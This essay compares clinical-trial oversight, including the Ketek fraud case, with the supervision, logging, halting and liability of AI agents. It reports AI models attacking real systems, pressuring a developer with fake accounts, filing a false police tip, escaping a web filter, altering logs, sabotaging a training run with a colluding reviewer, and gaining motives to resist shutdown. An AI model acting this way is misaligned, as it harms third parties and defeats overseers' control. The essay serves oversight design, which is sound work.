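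Complete records are useful only if somebody can search them properly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. An AI-driven search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of relevant transcripts. In August, staff assembling records for METR noticed the missing set and found a fourth incident in it, dating from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, and found no further incidents of similar severity.

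The obligation to hand over records thus exposed a mistake in Anthropic's own search before the outsiders began work. Because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, it could also investigate an event seven months old. The wider search is reassuring, but less so than an independent one would be, because Claude was reviewing the work of Claude models.

### Running the agent again

An auditor can rerun an AI agent's work under the original conditions, which is impossible with a human data manager. If the auditor suspects that the agent closed queries carelessly, they can restore its old instructions and a copy of the database from that time, then give it the same reply from the hospital as many times as necessary.

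Auditors seldom learn enough from repeating an AI agent's run once. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 43 times with the model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of those runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, an auditor who did a single run would miss the behaviour 79% of the time, and would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

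The auditor can also change one detail at a time, a controlled comparison that an interview with a data manager could never provide. If the agent closes the query when the patient "felt odd" but leaves it open when the patient "felt dizzy", the wording probably made the difference. If it closes both, the auditor might next remove the nurse's confirmation that the reading was right.

All this depends on the old model still being available. A supplier may retire a version after a year, but a regulator may ask about the trial much later. The CRO should negotiate access to the exact version for as long as it has to keep the trial's records. If the supplier refuses, the CRO can run thorough tests before the version is retired and keep the results, though nobody will be able to test the model for a problem suspected later.

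### Reasons and altered logs

A log can show that the agent read a reply at 14:02 and closed the query at 14:03, but it is much weaker evidence of why. The agent may have missed the remark about the stairs, or noticed it and judged it unimportant, and the right remedy depends on which it was. An auditor could ask a data manager why they closed a query and compare the answer with notes and colleagues' accounts. An agent will also explain itself when asked, but Passi and Singh's warning about such explanations applies here too.

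Experts with detailed records can also disagree about why an agent behaved as it did. In the British exercise, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness that they were being tested. The answer matters a great deal to a deployer, but rerunning the agent does not settle the question, because a rerun is also a test.

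An agent with permission to write to its own log could change it. Rein (2026) observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. He argues that developers should still treat the systems that record what agents do as critical to security.

Under the transfer list, the data-query agent can write to the query log, which contains the queries themselves. The CRO therefore needs a second log, written by separate software, that the agent's account cannot access. Auditors can then compare the second log with records that neither the agent nor the CRO controls. If a hospital's mail system shows 212 messages from the agent in March and the CRO's log shows 209, somebody has to find the three missing from the log.

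## Escalating problems and stopping work

Someone has to act on the findings from monitoring, statistics and audits, and occasionally that means removing a hospital from the trial, dismissing a contractor or ending the trial. In an antibiotic trial in 2001 and 2002, the CRO found serious problems at the busiest site and reported them, but the sponsor submitted the site's data to the FDA anyway.

### From a finding to a decision

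Suppose a monitor in the blood pressure trial discovers that one hospital has given three patients a double dose. Sections 3.9 to 3.13 of the ICH guideline describe what should happen next:

1. The sponsor deals with any immediate hazard. Here it would tell the hospital to stop giving the drug and check on the three patients.
2. The monitor sends the sponsor a report with the significant findings and the actions needed, including any left over from earlier reports.
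3. The sponsor decides what to do and records the decision and its outcome.
4. The sponsor looks for the root cause. Perhaps the pharmacy keeps two strengths of the drug in nearly identical boxes.
5. The sponsor corrects the problem, prevents it from recurring, and confirms that the remedy works. It might relabel the boxes at all 40 hospitals and then check a few.
6. If the problem is likely to have a significant effect on patients or results, the sponsor notifies the regulator, the ethics committee or both, as the law requires.
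7. If a hospital or contractor keeps breaking the rules despite attempts to correct it, the sponsor should consider ending its participation.

ICH sets no deadlines for these steps beyond words such as "timely" and "promptly". The American rule, section 312.56(b), is stricter about investigators. A sponsor that discovers an investigator breaking the rules must promptly either secure compliance or stop sending the drug, end the investigator's participation and notify FDA. The sponsor makes the decision under both texts, even when the CRO found the problem.

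### Data monitoring committees

A sponsor is badly placed to decide whether to stop its own trial, because it has money at stake and its staff usually aren't supposed to know which patients are getting the drug. Suppose that halfway through the blood pressure trial, 15 patients have had a stroke. The sponsor's staff see only the total, but an independent data monitoring committee can see that 12 of the 15 were taking the drug.

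ICH lets the sponsor decide whether to set up such a committee. The members need relevant expertise, and their conflicts of interest must be managed. They must also follow written procedures and document their decisions. The sponsor can reject a recommendation to stop the trial, but inspectors could later read the committee's records and ask why.

The committee also needs to agree in advance on how strong the evidence must be before it acts, because repeated looks at the data make false alarms more likely. If it looked five times and acted whenever the difference reached the usual 5% significance level, a drug with no effect would appear to differ from the placebo about 14% of the time. Committees therefore often use stricter limits for early looks. A deployer that checks its agent's figures every hour should also expect some false alarms.

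A committee can judge only the data that hospitals report. It would have learned little from the busiest site in the antibiotic trial, which reported no side effects for its first 360 patients.

### Ketek Study 3014

The drug company Aventis wanted to sell an antibiotic called Ketek. Study 3014 compared Ketek with an established antibiotic, mainly on safety, in ordinary doctors' practices. Aventis planned to enroll 24,000 patients. It hired the CRO PPD to monitor the trial and a commercial ethics board, Copernicus, to review it.

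Anne Kirkman Campbell, the doctor who enrolled the most patients, practised alone in rural Alabama and had never run a study regulated by FDA. Aventis paid her $400 per patient. FDA's *Warning Letter* of 23 October 2007 to Sanofi-Aventis, the company formed when Aventis merged with a competitor, gives the sequence of events at her site.

| Date | What happened | Patients enrolled there |
|---|---|---|
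| 29 November 2001 | PPD's monitors visit and find that a coordinator has dated consent forms for patients and for the doctor | 65 |
| 3 December 2001 | Aventis allows sites to enroll up to 500 patients; the protocol recommended no more than 50 | Not given |
| 17–18 January 2002 | Aventis's auditor finds more consent problems, and staff who do not know which side effects to report | 327 |
| 18–21 February 2002 | PPD's monitors return and find signs of fraud | 407, the final total |
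| 4 March 2002 | PPD and Aventis discuss the findings by telephone and agree on a plan | 407 |
| 1–5 April 2002 | PPD's monitors visit again, after every patient has finished | 407 |
| July 2002 | Aventis submits the trial's results to FDA | 407 |

In February, PPD told Aventis that the site had often enrolled 10 to 15 patients within seconds or a minute of one another, mostly while the office was closed for lunch. One patient's signature on a consent form resembled the coordinator's handwriting. The blood results looked "so uniform as to potentially be the same sample".

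Aventis asked one of its statisticians about the blood results. He meant to calculate how likely the matches were by chance, but could not settle on a definition of "similar". Instead he compared within-day and overall variation in the results at Kirkman Campbell's site and the two next-largest sites. Results at her site varied less within a day than expected, but so did those at one of the other two, and he concluded that a systematic pattern at her site was unlikely. He had treated a second suspicious site as evidence that the first was normal, when it would have made more sense to investigate both. The same mistake is easy to make when comparing copies of an AI agent that share a fault.

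The rest of the plan relied mainly on asking Kirkman Campbell to explain herself. She refused to discuss the findings by telephone and left most letters unanswered. The trial team wrote more than 125 "memos to file", notes that each recorded a violation and were supposed to train her not to repeat it. An Aventis manager later conceded to FDA that the memos had little value as training, because the team wrote most of them after all the patients had finished the trial.

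At another site, an attempt to fix missing consent forms led to new false records. The doctor had no written consent from 30 patients, so Aventis asked PPD to have the patients sign with the current date and note their earlier oral consent. PPD's monitors then found that several forms were backdated.

According to FDA (2007), its criminal investigators gathered evidence that more than 200 of Kirkman Campbell's 407 patients had not taken part in the trial and that one did not exist. She pleaded guilty to mail fraud and was sentenced to 57 months in prison. In its letter, FDA blamed Aventis for failing to secure her compliance promptly or remove her. FDA had inspected eight of the trial's sites and considered the data from four of them unreliable.

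### What the monitor and the companies told Congress

Ann Marie Cisneros, one of the PPD monitors who visited in February, testified at a hearing on 12 February 2008 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud*, 2008). Before the visit, she knew that Kirkman Campbell had enrolled about 1% of the adults in Gadsden, while another site in the town had enrolled 12 people. At Kirkman Campbell's site, Cisneros found a discrepancy in every consent form she reviewed.

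Cisneros feared for the patients and telephoned Copernicus during the visit, which monitors did not normally do. She recalled speaking to its president, who said she would wait to see what Aventis did. Cisneros also sent her findings to PPD's head of quality assurance, copied in Aventis, and took part in the March call. "I knew it, PPD knew it, and Aventis knew it," she told Congress.

The three organizations gave different explanations:

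- Paul Chew of Sanofi-Aventis, who had not worked on the trial, said that Aventis had submitted the data in good faith and could not confirm fraud. FDA's investigators could question patients, he said, and Aventis had not done so. He wished that the company had telephoned FDA.
- Fred Eshelman, PPD's chief executive, said that its contract required it to report a noncompliant investigator to Aventis, but gave it no authority to remove her or report her to FDA.
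- Sharon Hill Price, the head of Copernicus, denied having taken the call. Her staff had found a note of it in a computer file, under an employee's name. Nobody had passed the note to the ethics board.

Douglas Loveland, an FDA agent who reinvestigated the case, thought Aventis should have known. But he could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that it did, partly because the company had an answer to each individual allegation. The study director had told him that Aventis would submit the data unless it had reasonable proof of fraud. Loveland objected that the FDA needs reliable data, and that sloppy data are unreliable too.

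Aventis's main mistake was to demand proof of fraud before it would act, when doubts about the site were already enough to justify suspending enrolment or leaving out the site's data. Sanofi-Aventis has since changed its procedure so that serious noncompliance triggers an investigation even without suspected fraud.

### Late checks and an ineffective warning

If Aventis had halted enrolment at Kirkman Campbell's site after PPD's first visit, 342 of the site's 407 patients would never have joined the trial. By the January audit, a halt would have kept out only 80. The site had already passed the recommended maximum of 50 patients at the first visit, and four days later Aventis raised the limit tenfold without increasing its monitoring enough.

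When a site grows this fast, it is better to schedule visits by the number of patients enrolled than by date. PPD could have scheduled a visit after every 50 patients, for instance, and barred further enrolment until the monitors had reported. Sanofi-Aventis told Congress that it now visits sites soon after the first patients join and limits how many patients a site may enrol, and how quickly. Supervisors of an AI agent can similarly schedule reviews by the number of actions the agent takes.

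But earlier visits would not have been enough, because Aventis did little with the warnings it received. PPD raised its concerns within two weeks of the February visit, more than four months before Aventis submitted the data. PPD had the evidence but no authority to remove the doctor. Aventis could have done so, but it needed the results for its application. The ethics board could also have intervened, but it never saw the note.

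FDA was also slow to act on a warning. Its agent Robert West, who led the investigation of Kirkman Campbell, recommended in 2003 that the agency inspect more sites and look into what Aventis had known. FDA did not open an investigation of the company until March 2006.

### Unintended actions by Anthropic's models

AI developers have also detected problems late. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carrying them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to the Philadelphia police and collected information about unsolved murders. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes how the model sent in a false tip, posing as a person who might know something about a case.

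Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. The police said it took two months to detect and report, and called the delay unacceptable. The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the delay would have been just as long if a detective had acted on it.

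On 9 October, Anthropic published a wider account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on several real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

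A contractor contributed to four earlier incidents in which Anthropic's models attacked outside systems during hacking tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same partner built the tests for all four incidents. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access.

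The connection let the models reach real systems, but it is only part of the root cause. Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. In some of the original incidents, models had tried to stop the task. Anthropic thinks such attacks are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry them out.

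Disconnecting the internet would therefore have solved only part of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company also built to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A trial monitor can rarely step in before a mistake happens.

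### OpenAI's pause

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a system can look up, and used it to reach a public chatbot. The run was supposed to use a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident. The company's safety case, its written argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

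OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it says this wider pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the start of the pause hours after a 25 September disclosure that agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI had warned the agencies involved.

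OpenAI would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and having testers attack the system again. This resembles ICH's advice to confirm that a remedy works. However, OpenAI itself decided whether it had met these conditions.

A procedure that OpenAI introduced in August handles uncertainty much better than Aventis did. Aventis went ahead with its submission despite unresolved doubts, whereas OpenAI's procedure requires a pause. Monitoring software alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and they must pause the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false (Fortune, 2026). By September, Fortune (2026) was describing the pause as automatic and said that Anthropic had built a similar tool.

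OpenAI now also has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company has reason to test it regularly, since TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed in the September incident. If the August time limits still apply, up to an hour can pass before the order is given, so the 35 seconds are only about 1% of the longest delay. But 35 seconds is still too slow to stop an agent like the one that wiped a database in nine seconds.

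### Who decides to stop an agent

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group somewhat resembles a data monitoring committee. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Unlike a trial committee, which is made up of outsiders, the group consists of OpenAI leaders.

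The framework also commits OpenAI to halt development of any model that reaches the "Critical" risk level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought OpenAI's models might already have passed that level. The commitment is voluntary, and OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached the level. The September pause shows that a company can stop its own work at considerable cost, but a safeguard that depends on the company's willingness to use it is weaker than one an outsider can invoke.

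The CRO that runs the data-query agent has a stake in continuing too, because the agent saves it staff. The sponsor could therefore reserve the right to suspend the agent, let the CRO's staff report problems to it directly, and agree on the responses in advance. The plan might look like this:

| Finding | Immediate response | Who may restore the agent's rights |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital receives the same query twice | The data manager apologises and reports the fault; the agent continues | Nobody needs to |
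| The share of queries closed after the first reply leaves its acceptable range | The agent may draft queries but not close them | The data manager, after reading a sample of the closed queries |
| The agent closes a query about a possible side effect | All 40 copies lose the right to close queries, and the data manager tells the investigator the same day | The CRO's head of quality, once the agent passes tests on similar cases |
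| The agent opens the list showing who gets the drug | Software cuts off all access and saves the logs | The sponsor's head of quality assurance, who has no targets to meet in this trial |

Any data manager should be able to stop the agent without asking permission. Restarting it should require more authority, because a mistaken restart could hide more side effects, while a mistaken stop delays some queries by a few hours.

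When one copy of the AI agent misses a side effect, the response covers all 40 copies because they share a model. Stopping only that copy would leave the same fault in the copies at the other 39 hospitals. In a trial, by contrast, the sponsor can close one hospital and let the others continue.

The CRO should also avoid its own version of memos to file. The quickest response to an agent's mistake is to add a sentence to its instructions, such as "watch for remarks about feeling odd", but this only records the problem until somebody has rerun the failed case and some differently worded ones. If the agent repeats the mistake after two tested corrections, for example, the CRO could permanently withdraw the duty involved.

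### Leaving work in a safe state

Closing a trial site at a hospital can take weeks, because patients there may still be taking the drug and need care elsewhere. ICH therefore asks a sponsor that removes a site to limit the effects on participants and results. An AI agent can stop in seconds, but it may also leave work unfinished.

Suppose the data-query agent reads that a patient "felt odd on the stairs" and correctly leaves the query open, but is halted before it can alert the data manager. The remark then sits in a queue that nobody is reading. Or suppose the agent sends a query but is halted before recording it. When it restarts, it sends the query again.

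Ordinary software engineering can prevent much of this. The agent's software can record each intended action under a unique number before carrying it out, then check after a restart whether the action went through. When the agent stops, the software can send a named data manager every unfinished item, listing possible side effects first. Sub-agents and scheduled messages have to stop too, or the translator might keep sending queries after the main agent has stopped.

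How abruptly the CRO should stop an agent depends on the fault. If the agent is opening records it has no right to see, the CRO should cut off its access at once and deal with any unfinished work afterwards. If it is only closing too many queries, it can lose permission to close them and still hand over its remaining work in an orderly way.

The CRO also needs to review what the agent has already done. The agent handles 5,000 queries a week and closes about 3,500 of them after the first reply. If a faulty update was installed ten days before anyone noticed, about 5,000 closed queries are suspect. The CRO could use software to find replies that contain more than a number and a reason, and have people read those first. It should also check a random sample of the rest, since the search may miss some faulty closures.

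Finally, somebody has to do the work while the agent is off. At five minutes a query, 5,000 queries would take more than ten data managers a full week, and a CRO that has let those people go will be reluctant to stop the agent. It doesn't need to keep all ten, because if one query in 20 is urgent, those would take one person half the week, and the rest could wait a few days. Production lines in a factory like ZTE's need materials every hour, so the factory would need a manual or simpler automatic system that can take over immediately.

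## Liability, sanctions and outside approval

Stopping an agent or closing a trial site costs money immediately, while the harm it prevents may never be seen. Companies do it anyway, partly because they could lose far more later. In drug trials, the largest loss comes when the regulator refuses to approve the drug.

### What a sponsor and a CRO stand to lose

Suppose the CRO in the blood pressure trial skips half its monitoring visits. The sponsor can claim damages under the contract, although CROs often negotiate a cap on what they owe. The sponsor can also give its next trial to a competitor. If the CRO took on the monitoring in writing, FDA can act against it directly. FDA can also disqualify doctors who repeatedly or deliberately break the rules, so that they can no longer receive experimental drugs to test. It can bar people with certain drug-related convictions from working for companies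 that apply for drug approval. Fraud can lead to prison, as it did for the doctor in the Ketek trial.

A company that cared only about money would pay for a check if:

p × L > c

A company has a financial reason to skip a check when the check costs more than the expected loss from skipping it, which is the size of the possible loss multiplied by how much skipping raises its chance. Suppose a check costs $500,000 and skipping it adds two percentage points to the chance of serious trouble. For a CRO whose liability is capped at $5 million, the expected loss is $100,000, so skipping the check looks profitable. For a sponsor that could lose a drug worth $400 million, the expected loss is $8 million, so the check is well worth its cost.

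Real companies also act from conscience and habit, and they often misjudge p. But the calculation shows why it makes sense to keep the sponsor responsible after it hires a CRO. The sponsor has the most to lose, so it has the strongest reason to watch the contractor.

### FDA's refusal of govorestat

Applied Therapeutics was testing the drug govorestat when a vendor deleted its trial data. The company developed govorestat for classic galactosemia, an inherited disorder in which the body cannot break down the sugar galactose. On 27 November 2024, Applied Therapeutics (2024) announced that FDA had cited deficiencies in the application and could not approve it in its current form.

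*Beware of BIMO* (2025), by the law firm Cooley, reports that Applied Therapeutics disclosed FDA's warning letter on 2 December, shareholders sued on 17 December, and the founder and chief executive resigned on 20 December. By then the share price had fallen about 90% in less than a month, according to Fierce Biotech's *Applied Therapeutics CEO steps down in wake of FDA rejection*.

A year later the drug company Cycle agreed to buy Applied Therapeutics for 8.8 cents a share. Ropes & Gray (2025), the law firm that advised Applied Therapeutics on the sale, reports that shareholders could receive up to 10 cents more per share if FDA approved a drug for galactosemia within eight years. The possible payment for that approval was larger than the cash price of the company.

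The deleted data were probably not the only reason FDA refused to approve the drug. The trial had missed its main goal in 2023, as Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Applied filing for rare disease approval on clinical grounds* points out, though FDA has sometimes approved drugs for rare diseases despite such a miss. Citeline's *Deleted Clinical Trial Data Derailed Applied Therapeutics’ Govorestat NDA* reports that the deletion and the dosing errors contributed. That is plausible, because after the miss the company had to persuade FDA with other results, and FDA could not fully verify some of them.

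The shareholders allege that the company kept promoting the drug without disclosing the deletion or the dosing error. Investors used to rely heavily on a company's own account of an FDA refusal. *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) reports that FDA published 89 refusal letters on 4 September 2025, including, for the first time, letters about drugs it had not later approved. Publishing the letter makes a refusal more damaging for a company that has misled its investors.

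### Vendors that FDA can barely reach

The sponsor bore the penalties, although a vendor had deleted the data. FDA's warning letter, *Applied Therapeutics, Inc* (2024), does not name the vendor. It gave the sponsor 15 business days to explain its remedies and warned of further regulatory action if the remedies were inadequate. The vendor may have lost a client or privately paid damages.

FDA would have found it harder to cite the vendor, because FDA inspectors have to link each finding to a rule. The drug-testing rules impose duties on sponsors, investigators and CROs, and a firm that processes trial data without formally taking on any of the sponsor's duties may be none of these.

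Jamie Colgin, writing on the blog of the compliance data company Redica, describes a 25-day FDA inspection of CoreLab Partners in the summer of 2010. The firm's radiologists assessed medical images for trials. The inspectors thought the audit trails in its image software were inadequate. They also found that the firm had discarded copies of documents that could have shown whether the radiologists did not know which treatment each patient had received.

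CoreLab was not a CRO, so FDA wrote some findings as if the firm were a sponsor and others as if its radiologists were the trial's investigators. For instance, it cited the weak audit trails as a breach of an investigator's duty to keep adequate case histories. Colgin thinks the findings were well written but awkward, because the rules do not match how companies now divide the work. This is one old case from a commercial blog, and she says there are few others to draw on.

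An AI supplier could easily be in CoreLab's position. If its model silently drops remarks about side effects, FDA can act against the sponsor, and against the CRO for any duty the CRO took on. But a supplier that only licensed software to the CRO may not have broken any rule an inspector can cite. The supplier bears the sponsor's losses only if the contracts linking the sponsor, CRO and supplier pass them on.

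### An agent has nothing to lose

These penalties deter someone who can foresee them and would suffer from them. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that an AI agent may be able to foresee penalties without suffering from them. The paper calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry", in which the agent selects the action but the people and institutions around it bear the consequences.

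DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could loosen a numerical tolerance so that the run finishes, and so hide a real physical problem. A scientist could take the same shortcut, but would know that a colleague might find out and that this could damage their career. The agent might predict just as well that the change would hide the problem, but it has no career to damage. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down afterwards, but that repairs a product and does not threaten anyone when the choice is made.

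Fear of punishment can deter people but not AI agents, though this difference is easy to exaggerate. The Ketek doctor could foresee prison and committed fraud anyway. An agent also has no use for the fees that tempted her. But its training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks, which would push it towards shortcuts with no fear of punishment to hold it back.

A developer could try to give an agent something to lose, such as a lasting interest in continuing to run. DeBardeleben warns that this might backfire, because such an agent would have a reason to resist shutdown or hide its mistakes. Penalties could then make audits less reliable. Trying this on the data-query agent would be unwise, since the CRO depends on an honest record of the queries the agent closed.

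### Sanctions on the developer and the deployer

The obvious reply to DeBardeleben is that the law can treat AI agents as it treats autopilots. When an autopilot fails, the law can hold the manufacturer and the airline liable rather than the autopilot. DeBardeleben accepts most of this, and the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face supports it. OpenAI's agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days without a person directing each one. But people had told the system to pursue advanced hacking, weakened its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. The threat of a large penalty could have changed any of those three decisions.

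DeBardeleben objects that liability decides who pays after a failure, while something else has to stop the action beforehand. Liability helps only if it leads the company to install controls, such as narrow permissions and a reviewer separate from the agent. Even a separate reviewer can fail. In a simulation Anthropic ran, an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and the AI model reviewing its work shared the objection and so did not report the sabotage.

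A penalty on a company is also useful only if the company could have known about the fault and done something about it. In the blood pressure trial, knowledge and control are spread over three firms:

| Party | What it can know | What it can control | Where its knowledge or control runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model was trained and how it did in tests | The model, its updates and the notice customers get | The trial's protocol and the permissions the CRO grants |
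| CRO, as deployer | The agent's instructions, permissions and logs | What the agent can reach, who reviews it and when it stops | The model's training, and any update nobody announced |
| Sponsor | The protocol, and whatever the CRO has to report | The contract, including a right to suspend the agent | The agent's daily work, unless the sponsor reads the logs |

Suppose the agent closes the query about the patient who "felt odd on the stairs". If the CRO never tested it on vague remarks, the CRO could have found the fault and should bear the cost. If the developer replaced the model overnight without telling anyone, the developer is the better party to hold liable. The case is difficult if the agent passed tests on 3,000 replies and had a careful reviewer but still missed this one, because nobody would pay under a rule that penalises only carelessness.

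*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) addresses that case. It starts from the problem that approving each action defeats the purpose of an agent, while reviewing overall patterns catches some harms too late. In its example, an agent manages a professor's mail and declines meetings. Each refusal is reasonable, but after a week most of the people the agent has turned away are students who needed supervision.

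Their remedy is for the person in charge to set an agenda before the agent starts, covering the agent's purposes and limits, the values it should weigh, and the points at which it must hand over to a person. Afterwards, the person in charge reviews what the agent did and revises the agenda. The transfer list for the data-query agent does much of this, but it contains no values to weigh when the rules don't cover a case.

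Baum and colleagues argue that the professor owes the students an explanation because she had the chance to take precautions, even if she was careful and could not have foreseen the harm. They call this strict moral answerability. Owing an explanation does not make her blameworthy, since she may be able to show that the refusals were right, or that they were wrong but she had a good excuse. The firm that supplied the agent may also owe a full explanation, because one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's.

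FDA similarly made Applied Therapeutics answer for its vendor's deletion. But an explanation doesn't compensate the people harmed, and Baum and colleagues leave open who should. Their account is also about a single person in charge, so a CRO or a bank would have to decide which of its staff owes the explanation.

Strict liability would go further by making a company pay for certain harms whether or not it was careless. A company that deploys AI agents would then look for precautions that a court might never think to require. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a start-up has $2 million, liability above that amount gives it no further reason to take care unless the law also requires insurance.

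### How contracts for agents divide the burden

Companies are already addressing this in contracts, before courts have settled it. *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the terms now emerging. Some give the customer a "kill-switch" right to suspend an agent immediately, even if the supplier disagrees. Others require the agent to run alongside the existing process until its performance is proven, or give the supplier a fixed time to retrain a faulty model. A supplier may also have to keep audit logs and step in when the agent's behaviour drifts, even if the service is still available.

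Customers and suppliers disagree most about legal compliance. Customers want suppliers to guarantee that an agent complies with the law and will keep doing so, and to give notice when the model changes. Suppliers prefer to make each party responsible for what it controls, such as the training data, the deployment environment or the final use.

Dividing duties by control fits the table above fairly well, but is difficult when one mistake has two causes. The agent might miss the remark about the stairs because the model reads vague language poorly and because the CRO's instructions mention only "symptoms". Each firm can then blame the other. The CRO could rerun the case once with better instructions and once with another model to see which change fixes the mistake, but the contract would have to give it access to both models.

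The terms that Morgan Lewis describes assign tasks and rights to act, but who pays for a failure usually depends on other clauses, such as indemnities and caps on damages. A CRO that owes its sponsor up to $5 million but can recover only $50,000 from its AI supplier carries nearly all the financial risk of a fault in a model it did not build. It can negotiate a higher cap with the supplier, buy insurance or give the agent less to do.

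### Ethics review, consent and permission to start

Liability applies after harm has occurred, but in trials the regulator and the ethics committee can also stop the work before it starts. An American sponsor usually has to wait 30 days after applying to the FDA, which can put the trial on hold during that time. Each patient then has to agree to take part, after hearing about the trial's purpose, its risks and the other treatments available, and can leave at any time.

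Some of this protection would extend to the data-query agent's work, because the trial has an ethics committee and its patients have signed consent forms. Most agents work in settings that have neither. An agent reorganising a shared booking might cancel the ticket of another passenger, who never agreed to deal with it and may not know it exists.

The passenger may also struggle to get the mistake corrected. Shi and DiFranzo found that only one of the 63 public sources they examined clearly described a way to challenge an agent's actions. They point out that an operator can have a complete technical record while the person affected has no notice, reference number or way to get a correction. Companies may offer remedies that they do not document publicly, but these are of little use if the people affected cannot find them.

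Asking everyone for consent would be impractical. An agent that sends 10,000 messages a day would need 10,000 agreements, and people would soon agree without reading the requests. More modestly, Shi and DiFranzo suggest telling an affected person what the agent did, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get the action corrected. Baum and colleagues add that people need recognised standing to complain and the resources to do it. But these measures give people a remedy only afterwards, whereas a patient can refuse before anything happens.

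### The law in December 2026

No American law requires a company to obtain a general licence before releasing an AI model. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could have access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. This resembles FDA's 30-day wait before a trial can begin, but FDA can forbid the trial, whereas the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

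However, the government has other powers. In June it barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. DeBardeleben explains that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the restriction. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the overall arrangement as licensing in practice.

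OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a separate accord with President Trump on 29 September. Each must now set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Faisal notes that the accord has no penalties for missing a deadline.

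Two weeks before the signing, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause had asked the Senate for mandatory standards and audits. In a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), the coalition argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". California, New York and Illinois have already gone beyond voluntary commitments by enacting laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

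*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What a developer would face before release | Who would test the model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
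| MONITOR Act | A requirement to obtain approval | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the company |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the trial system. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before release. The earlier test matters because the threat of refusing release has little force when a company never intends to sell the model. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would help the passenger with the cancelled ticket, but developers have little control over the permissions customers grant, so they might respond by restricting what customers can do.

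The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed it this month, those parts would not apply until the middle of 2028. All three proposals apply mainly to developers of the most advanced models, so they would do little to regulate how a CRO or a bank supervises an agent.

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people and monitor the system. If a deployer has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system logs it controls for at least six months.

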